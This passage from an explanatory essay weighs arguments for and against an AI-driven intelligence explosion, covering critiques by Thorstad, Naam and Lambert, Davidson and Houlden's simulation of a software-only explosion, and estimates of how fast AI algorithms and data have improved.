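Thorstad then argues that the best-known defences of the hypothesis do not meet the burden of proof. Chalmers proposed that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. The comparison is a single observation, from a time when easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

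The other target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he calculates how fast an AI's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort going into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He supposes that capability had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds more units than the last, so recalcitrance must have been falling in proportion. If AI then supplies the effort, and supplies more as it improves, growth is hyperbolic. This is essentially Yudkowsky's equation from 2008, with E equal to 2.

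In the working-paper version, Thorstad (2022) replied that research effort had not been constant. By 2014 the semiconductor industry needed about eighteen times as much research as in 1971 to keep Moore's law going. He concluded that recalcitrance had been rising and that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

Thorstad's conclusion follows from the figure of eighteen only if intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, a roughly two-million-fold increase. By the end, a doubling took eighteen times as much effort as at the start but added about two million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If AI effort rose in step with transistor numbers, this record would lower E from 2 to about 1.8, which is still explosive. Thorstad's case against Bostrom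 therefore depends mainly on his fifth reason, the one most sensitive to the choice of scale.

*Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, responds to recent philosophical criticism of this kind. It distinguishes strong and weak versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and faces much less compelling objections. It also defends the strong version with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar view of the weak version but gives up more of the strong one. It judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds a rapid, safety-relevant change in capabilities credible.

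The critics may disagree little with the weaker version. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. If his argument succeeds, it rules out a sustained rise to machines orders of magnitude beyond people, but still allows ten years of progress to happen in two.

### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

The sceptics of 2026 write about AI systems that already do some of the work of improving AI. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted early on that the price of solar power would fall, accepts this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology. His main claim is that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

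On a scale where a loop of strength 1 barely sustains itself, this puts the present loop between 0.1 and 0.2. If this strength corresponds to E in the simple growth model, then with E at 0.2 and no additional staff or chips, each doubling takes about 1.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next three would take 21, 36 and 63 months.

AI progress has not slowed down like that. Naam attributes the steady pace to exponentially growing resources, and suggests companies may need better AI just to maintain that pace. He bases his estimate on a model of the loop and cites data from OpenAI as evidence that the loop is weak. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He also says that the field needs better data and that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

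An estimate like this depends on how the graphs behind it measure AI capability. Two common measures are Epoch AI's capabilities index, which gives a score in points, and the task horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Naam discusses how to convert one into the other. Steady gains in points can correspond to repeated doublings of the task horizon, so the same progress can look linear on one graph and exponential on the other.

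The choice of measure would not matter if the whole calculation used the same one. For example, suppose that doubling research effort doubles the task horizon, an elasticity of 1, and that a 1 percent longer horizon raises research output by 0.2 percent, an elasticity of 0.2. The loop's strength is the product, 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. With a measure that quadruples whenever the horizon doubles, the elasticities become 2 and 0.1, and the product is still 0.2. But someone who takes the first elasticity from one measure and the second from the other gets 0.4 or 0.1. Mistakes of that size could account for much of a fivefold difference.

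A harder problem is that neither axis may track the ability to do research. Models could gain many points on tests while adding little to the design of their successors, then add a great deal once they can run whole projects. The loop measured today would then be a poor guide to how it behaves after full automation. Naam's estimate is good reason to doubt that current AI sustains its own acceleration, but it is weaker evidence about systems that no longer need human researchers.

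The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, called himself agnostic and noted that the case rests on many assumptions. When introducing the essay, he argued that AI would become strongly superhuman in most respects even without an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, later doubted that discussions of AI safety should revolve around such an explosion.

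### Lambert's account of friction

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, looks at how companies build them. He expects a year or more of rapid progress as coding assistants make hard engineering problems manageable. But he argues that a runaway loop would require models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the loop to lose no efficiency as it runs. He thinks friction undermines all three conditions, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

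One source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's prediction error on a fixed test, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy has released a tool that lets them do this directly on the chips. But lower error does not always make a model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert estimates that in post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, more than 90 percent of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially in doing so without making the model worse at other tasks.

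*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an experiment that supports this view. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from human papers that were not yet public, and the original authors judged the results. The agents could do the engineering but were poor at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning failed approaches. The experiment covered only two questions, so it shows a weakness in mid-2026 models but not how long that weakness will last.

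Lambert also relies on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Lambert quotes a summary of the idea, which cites a study in which patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. That is weak support, because the count also depends on patent law and on how companies use patents.

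A more specific claim is that adding agents brings more and more repetition. *Rebooting the singularity* assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. A commenter on the paper objected that human researchers each bring different ideas and training, while copies of one system are identical. Davidson's co-author replied with an imaginary researcher called Ava. A company that could copy her would get someone as good every time, while one that kept hiring would have to settle for weaker candidates. The co-author added that copies can learn different things after they are made. The commenter agreed that a couple of copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company made up only of Avas would share her blind spots and suffer from groupthink. Both effects are probably real, so the first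 few copies may well add more than the same number of new hires, while the thousandth may add almost nothing.

### How evidence could test these claims

Researchers could settle the disagreement about copies fairly cheaply by giving the same open research problem to ten agents, then a hundred, then a thousand, and counting how many different useful results they produce. Lambert's forecast of linear progress is harder to test until someone specifies how to measure progress, as the Elo example shows.

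To test the fixed-step argument, companies would have to record how much of each development cycle goes into thinking and how much into waiting for factories, experiments or training runs. If AI halves the thinking time and the cycle barely gets shorter, the waiting is a limit. If the waits shrink as well, growth could follow one of the faster rows in the table. A rising number of new products would not show that cycles are getting shorter, because a company can run more projects at once while each one takes as long as before. Similar records in biology would show whether Amodei's tenfold speed-up is possible.

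Testing Naam's estimate requires a research group whose staff and chips stay fixed while its AI tools improve. Testing Hanson's objection requires matching records of research effort and hardware progress. He did not have these in 1998, but economists have since collected them for semiconductors.

Thorstad's claims about bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of discovery are empirical too, but experiments can't establish how improbable an intelligence explosion should have seemed before anyone looked at the evidence. Early measurements also can't show that growth would continue through many further doublings.

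## The view that better software alone could sustain the acceleration

Most of the delays in the sceptics' arguments are waits for physical things such as factories and power plants. In a report that Forethought published in March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI progress would still speed up if an AI company received no more chips once AI could do all the research that goes into improving AI.

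Software, in this view, means everything in AI development except the chips, including training methods, data, fine-tuning, and the programs that let a model use tools. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then look for the next improvement, so the pace of progress might not depend on hardware doubling times at all.

Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant to test whether the software feedback loop could sustain the acceleration by itself. They do not expect hardware to stop improving, and any new chips would add to the acceleration.

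The starting workforce would already be large, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. They estimated that a company able to train a leading model in 2025 could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. They expected millions of copies by the time of full automation. The copies might work slowly at first, and if each needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Even so, they guessed that this workforce could cut the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency from about six months to one or two.

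That is a one-time speed-up. It might fade as the easy discoveries run out.

### The return to research

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two possible outcomes with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, the four AIs then running need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle".

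Now suppose successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, and so on. The first doubling takes 2 months, the second 1.5 months and the third a little over 1 month, and the infinite series adds up to 8 months. Discoveries still get harder, but the workforce doubles each time while the work grows by only half.

The return to research, r, puts this into one number: the doublings of efficiency that come from each doubling of total research effort. The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

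1. One doubling of efficiency takes 1/r doublings of total effort, so total effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. If r stays constant, each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. AI labour grows in step with efficiency, so twice as many researchers share that work.
4. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. The growth rate changes by the inverse of this, 2^(1 − 1/r).

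Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months:

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 12, 16, 22, 29 |

In terms of the simple growth model, E equals 2 − 1/r, so an r of 2 is the case with E at 1.5.

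After full automation, the first doubling could take much less than 12 months. If it takes one month and r is 3, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year. They thought this was in the same range as a recent year of AI progress from software and new chips combined. So even if each doubling takes longer than the last, software alone could produce roughly a year's worth of progress, starting from systems that can already do AI research.

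From the record of past research, they judged a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" but were not confident either way. Their formula assumes that, as long as r stays constant, each doubling of effort brings the same number of doublings in efficiency. Solar panels and transistors have behaved roughly like this, with costs falling by a steady proportion each time total production doubled. But those trends are about production rather than research, and the evidence for AI is indirect. They considered the formula one of the more plausible places for a mistake that could overturn the analysis.

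It is also hard to define a doubling. Some improvements let the same chips run twice as many copies, which is easy to count. Others make each copy a better researcher. Eth and Davidson count such an improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many copies would. This lets them use one number for both kinds, but somebody still has to decide how many extra copies a smarter model is worth.

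### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

An r above 1 means that progress would accelerate, but it doesn't show how fast or for how long. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate both. In their scenario, a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The compute available for experiments and for running the AIs never grows.

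Their model adds a parameter, p, for how much extra labour helps at any given moment. If the number of researchers suddenly doubled, the pace of progress would be multiplied by 2^p. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The middle value of p is 0.3, the product of 0.6 and 0.5. They use 0.6 because people working in parallel get in each other's way, and 0.5 because they attribute only half of software progress to thinking and the rest to experimental compute.

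The formula in the previous table is the case where p is 1. With p at 0.3 and r at 2, successive doublings take 12, 10.8, 9.7 and 8.8 months instead of 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2. The threshold for acceleration is still r = 1, but above it doubling times shorten much more slowly.

The computer draws the inputs at random from these ranges, simulates the result, and repeats this many times:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
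|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

All four ranges involve a lot of judgement. For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden drew on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers implied speed-ups of 10, 21 or 28 depending on the question. These are opinions about a situation nobody has experienced. A simple economic calculation gave 15, with 30 times as many researchers speeding progress up 2.8 times and researchers who think 30 times as fast speeding it up 5.5 times, because faster researchers don't get in each other's way. Yudkowsky had already made this point about faster researchers and more researchers, without giving figures. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower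 middle value, 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

They start with an r of 1.4, measured in image recognition, and adjust it five times. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable models. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. They lower it to 3 because experimental compute stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer make the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2, assuming that returns will have worsened by the time AI takes over the research.

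The result is only just above the threshold, and leaving out the doubling for capability lowers r to about 0.6, below it. In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden leave out capability gains and still get an r between 1 and 2, but they do not apply the three reductions there. With those included, the range would be about 0.3 to 0.6. Ignoring capability is too harsh, since a better researcher can be worth far more than two ordinary ones. Still, the calculation shows that the case depends heavily on algorithms that produce better AI researchers, since running more copies of the same ones on the same hardware would probably not be enough.

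### What the simulation finds

Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, which they assume came half from software and half from chips. If chips stay fixed, three years of AI progress takes six years' worth of software progress. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT.

The middle two columns below show the simulated probabilities. The last two show what the probabilities would be if progress stayed at its initial speed and never met a limit, so that they depended only on the assumed range of initial speed-ups.

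| AI progress at the recent pace | Simulated, within one year | Simulated, within four months | Constant speed, within one year | Constant speed, within four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% | 60% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% | 17% | 0% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year probabilities to 60 and 20 percent, and say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. People usually quote these probabilities, which are almost the same with no feedback loop because, over a year, the simulations in which progress speeds up roughly offset those in which it slows down or hits a limit. Someone who thinks full automation would make software research only three times faster should therefore expect a much smaller explosion, even if they accept Davidson and Houlden's range for r.

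The feedback loop matters more for short bursts of progress. It roughly doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months. Ten years' progress in four months would be impossible without it, because the initial speed-up would have to be 60.

The middle values imply a fairly gentle acceleration. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each doubling is at first only about 3 percent shorter than the one before, which corresponds to an E of 1.05. Most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. The simulations with a much higher r produce the dramatic results.

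Davidson and Houlden also ran two variations. In one, the company has to train new models from scratch and uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. This barely changed the results. In the other, AI takes over the research gradually, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 percent. They attribute the increase to their inputs, since this version starts earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement.

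They do not expect thirty years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so thirty years of progress would require thirty tenfold increases, nearly twice the most they allow for.

Every version assumes that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experimental compute is 1, so extra thinking always helps, however scarce experiments become. This assumption is contested. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists the need for large experiments among the strongest objections to the idea that software alone could sustain the acceleration, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

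### How much better software could get

No algorithm will make a pocket calculator think like a leading scientist, so there is some limit to what better software can do. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is by comparing AI training with human learning.

A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations as a person grows up and learns. They suppose that the first AI able to automate the research will need 10^28 operations to train, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient than a person. To allow for error, they put the gap between a factor of 100 and a factor of one million.

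People are not perfectly efficient learners either. Davidson and Houlden list ways to improve on human learning and guess how much each would save:

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
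| The best of human variation combined | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Some of these gains have a clear basis. A machine learning expert spends at most a third of each day learning things relevant to the job, and probably much less. Brain cells also adjust their connections using only nearby signals, while AI training can adjust a whole network at once. But the sizes of the gains are mostly guesses, as Davidson and Houlden say. Multiplied together, the gains come to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and might count some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and people gives their range of 6 to 16 factors of ten.

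A few months earlier, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) had used the same method in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* and reached a different estimate of about 13 factors of ten, the midpoint of a range from 9 to 17. They assumed a training run of 10^29 operations instead of 10^28, which adds one factor of ten to the gap between the AI's training compute and a human learner's, and so increases the estimated room for improvement.

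Even the low end of these ranges is far beyond any gain on record. The 700-fold efficiency gain since GPT-2 is a little under three factors of ten.

### Tillman's doubts about the undertrained brain

The largest single gain in the list comes from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers worked out from language models in 2022. These laws describe how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a bigger network and more data. As a rule of thumb, a model should be trained on about 20 words or parts of words for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

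Davidson and Houlden apply the Chinchilla rule to the brain. They treat its roughly 10^14 connections as parameters and suppose that it takes in one piece of data per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 pieces. That is one piece of data for every 100,000 connections. By the rule, the brain is far too large for that much data, and a smaller network trained on more data could perform as well with much less compute. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for them that the saving would be a factor of about 30,000 (4.5 orders of magnitude).

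James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts this estimate. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson, Tillman points out that the estimate implies an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

The million years is less of a problem for an AI than for an animal, because a computer can work through many streams of data at once. The size is harder to accept, because it means that a network as small as a honeybee's brain could match a human one given enough data. The Chinchilla laws came from language models predicting text, and nobody has shown that they hold for brains. Davidson and Houlden accept that the best balance of size and data for a brain might be completely different, but still think it very plausible that people die long before they have learned all their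 brains could hold.

If Tillman is right, the simulation changes only a little. Removing the item leaves gains of about 3 to 9 factors of ten over human learning, instead of 4 to 14. Davidson and Houlden had already reduced the 14 to 10, so their overall range would fall only from 6–16 to about 5–15, unless the remaining gains also overlap. Three years of progress would still fit below the limit in every simulation, but ten years would fit less often.

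### Where the acceleration ends, and what it needs

Everyone on this side of the argument accepts that the acceleration ends. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Progress begins to slow as soon as r drops below 1, which can happen long before the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. If software can improve by 11 factors of ten in total, the acceleration would end before software had improved 100-fold, although progress would remain fast for some time afterwards.

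Davidson and Houlden say this assumption of a steady decline could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen early because further progress needs enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit. Measurements of r today can't show which will happen.

The argument also depends on AI doing all, or very nearly all, of the research. Eth and Davidson consider a stage at which AI does 95 percent of the tasks. The human staff can then concentrate on the other 5 percent, which get 20 times as much human effort as before. This could speed up research a great deal, but essential tasks left to a staff of fixed size would still limit the pace until AI took over those as well.

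People would also have to let the acceleration continue. The simulation includes no pauses for staff to understand the new systems, test their safety or settle legal questions. A compulsory review of every new generation would also limit the pace.

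## How fast algorithms have improved, and what the measurements leave out

Estimates of whether better software could sustain the acceleration start from how fast software has improved so far. Researchers can't observe this rate directly, because a new model usually has better algorithms, more training compute and more data than the last one, and companies rarely publish the details. Instead, they estimate how much of the improvement comes from the extra compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms.

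Cunningham and colleagues point out that economists measure productivity in the same way. Economists estimate how much extra output a country's additional workers and machines should have produced, and call the rest productivity growth, or the Solow residual. For AI, the usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, so dividing capability by compute gives efficiency. Both methods have the same weakness, which is that the residual includes everything the calculation left out. In AI, that includes better data, wrong guesses about compute, and training aimed at the tests.

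### The measured rates

People measured progress in algorithms long before large language models existed. In a 2013 survey of six fields, Katja Grace found that the contribution of better algorithms ranged from half that of better hardware to about the same. In a later study, researchers revived old computers to separate the effects of algorithms and hardware on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. Ho and colleagues, who review this work, add that progress varied widely across computer science and that many families of algorithms hardly improved.

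In image recognition, the compute needed to match the best system of 2012 fell 44-fold by 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

For language models, Ho and colleagues collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each one's size, amount of training data and error at predicting standard texts. They started from the Chinchilla formula:

error = floor + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other terms are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more each year, and found the yearly rates that best fitted the record. On this measure, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually round this to threefold a year, which is a doubling every 7.6 months. When they compared the pace before and after various dates, Ho and colleagues found a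 pronounced change only at the start of 2017.

Their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the nine years from 2014. They advise caution about this number because no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to include post-training as well. They measured capability by METR's task horizon, the length of task a model can complete. To find out what compute alone achieves, they looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in compute. Within a family, doubling the compute lengthened the horizon by about 37 percent, an elasticity of roughly 0.45. With rounded figures, the rest of the reasoning runs like this:

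1. The horizon of the best models had been doubling every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold a year.
2. With an elasticity of 0.45, that takes about 14 times as much effective compute each year.
3. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year.
4. Better algorithms must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.5.

The full calculation also gives 3.5, but with an interval from about 2 to 37. The rounded calculation gives almost 5 if the elasticity is 0.4 and 2.7 if it is 0.5, so two families of models are weak evidence for the result.

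The highest prominent estimate is a tenfold improvement a year for the whole training process. It comes from Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho calls it a best guess and gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times a year. The published estimates he reviewed range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their error bars.

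Some of this spread comes from having very few models to compare. A common method is to choose a level of capability and see how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a 244-million-fold gain per year. The statistical method assumes that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

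The GPT-2 example needs little statistical modeling because it directly compares how much training the same result takes with old and new methods. The 700-fold fall from 2019 to 2026 is equivalent to training efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months. However, the example covers only one fairly low target and measures only accuracy at predicting text.

A larger number sometimes appears alongside these. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year. That cost is the price of using a finished model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies cut their profit margins. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an earlier study of prices that tried to remove both effects by looking only at openly available models and dividing out the fall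 in hardware prices. After those adjustments, prices were still falling about threefold a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 example, from Cunningham and colleagues | Training needed for one fixed result | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole training process, by task horizon | 3.5 | 6.6 months |
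| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Whole training process, by judgement | 10 | 3.6 months |
| Roodman and Bye, for Epoch AI | Price of a benchmark score | 13 | 3.2 months |

The threefold figure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The tenfold figure also covers later stages, such as training models to reason step by step. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models alone improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. The two figures also cover different periods, because Ho and colleagues' data stop in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Companies publish very little about how much compute they use after pretraining, so outsiders can't properly measure the trend in those later stages. An improvement of two to four times a year seems a reasonable estimate for pretraining, but the evidence is too weak to choose between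 threefold and tenfold for the whole process.

### Looking for the inventions behind the trend

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the inventions that could explain a 22,000-fold rise in efficiency. They started with a small version of the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced its modern parts with older equivalents, one at a time, including the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training and the way the network keeps track of word order. Then they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy.

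Most of the modern parts improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would have made the modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Allowances for untested inventions, including better data, raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 to explain.

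Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the missing gains appear only in bigger models. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with as few as 2 million parameters or less and as many as 20 to 30 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. According to their fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. A Transformer with 2017-style parts improved with compute almost as quickly as the modern one, so the changes since 2017 helped about equally at every size they tested.

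The other gain that grew with scale came from the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more data. It replaced a 2020 rule that favoured bigger networks. The older rule worked nearly as well at the small scales on which its inventors had tested it, but wasted more and more compute as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the two rules' formulas, without training models.

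They then extended their curves to the training compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 operations:

| Change since 2012 | Gain in efficiency by 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
| From the older rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share of the total is best measured in doublings. The total is almost 12 doublings over 11 years, or about 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of those doublings. A researcher limited to 10^16 operations would have gained only about 20-fold from all these algorithms, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

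The totals are very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the 2023 figures extrapolate from them by a factor of at least 10,000. Changing the difference between the LSTM's and Transformer's slopes by 25 percent gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the small-scale results. Engineers have spent years learning to train large Transformers, and nobody has made a comparable effort with LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

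Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by James Tillman, discusses one reason to think the dependence on scale is stronger than this. Gundlach and colleagues count a constant twofold gain for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of a network's parameters for each word. Tillman cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold at large scale, and in both the gain kept growing with compute.

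So the exact total may be badly wrong, but the main finding seems fairly solid. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new inventions probably came from one or two old ones that became more valuable as companies bought more chips.

### If compute stopped growing

Progress in algorithms is hard to describe with a single rate because some gains depend on scale. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute every year and invents nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would grow by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM. The growth rate would be zero compared with an ordinary Transformer, because the design would always be twice as efficient.

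Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show what this could mean for self-improvement:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Compute, T | Algorithms, A | Capability, C | Measured efficiency, C/T |
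|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The algorithms become ten times better between the second row and the third, but capability does not rise. It then rises a hundredfold between the third row and the fourth, although only compute grows. Someone who measured efficiency in the usual way would see a tenfold improvement in algorithms over this last step, even though they had not changed.

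If AI worked like this, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon stop becoming more capable. They could keep discovering better algorithms, but they would need more chips to benefit from them. Hardware doubling times would then limit how fast AI could improve itself.

Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because compute was growing and they were looking for ways to use it. If compute had been scarce, researchers would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. They would have looked for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories do today. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware could do the same.

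That is possible, but there isn't much evidence yet that the small-scale gains exist. Anson Ho suspects that they are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them already. Tillman roughly compares progress at growing and fixed scales, using the larger totals from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency at the growing scale of leading models doubled about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer. Without an invention of that size, progress on fixed compute would be much slower still.

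Tillman adds that larger training runs make good ideas easier to recognise. An algorithm that needs a third of the compute its rivals need in a small test might need only a hundredth in a big one, and then even a clumsy version would beat them. So compute may have sped up the discovery of algorithms as well as making each one more valuable.

### Better data

Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages. Companies now filter these pages heavily, add text written by other models, and pay specialist firms for material aimed at particular skills. Anson Ho, who summarises the argument, notes that one of those firms, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

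Ho finds the argument about text from other models especially strong. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. But that 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Researchers who count only the smaller model's compute record a large efficiency gain that depended on training the larger model first.

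Ho and colleagues' method cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the difference directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a typical published recipe for building and training a model and a typical public text dataset. They trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 operations per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

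Six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient, a gain of 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two. Gundlach and colleagues also found that combining improvements brought a smaller gain than the separate results suggested.

This supports Millidge, at least for small models. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also point out that many changes to the recipes were meant to stop very large training runs from breaking down, not to save compute, and a small experiment cannot show that benefit. Because the comparison starts in 2019, it also leaves out the arrival of the Transformer, the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' account.

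In both experiments, changes to the network and the training procedure since then appear to have brought only modest savings at small scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates that such changes have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018.

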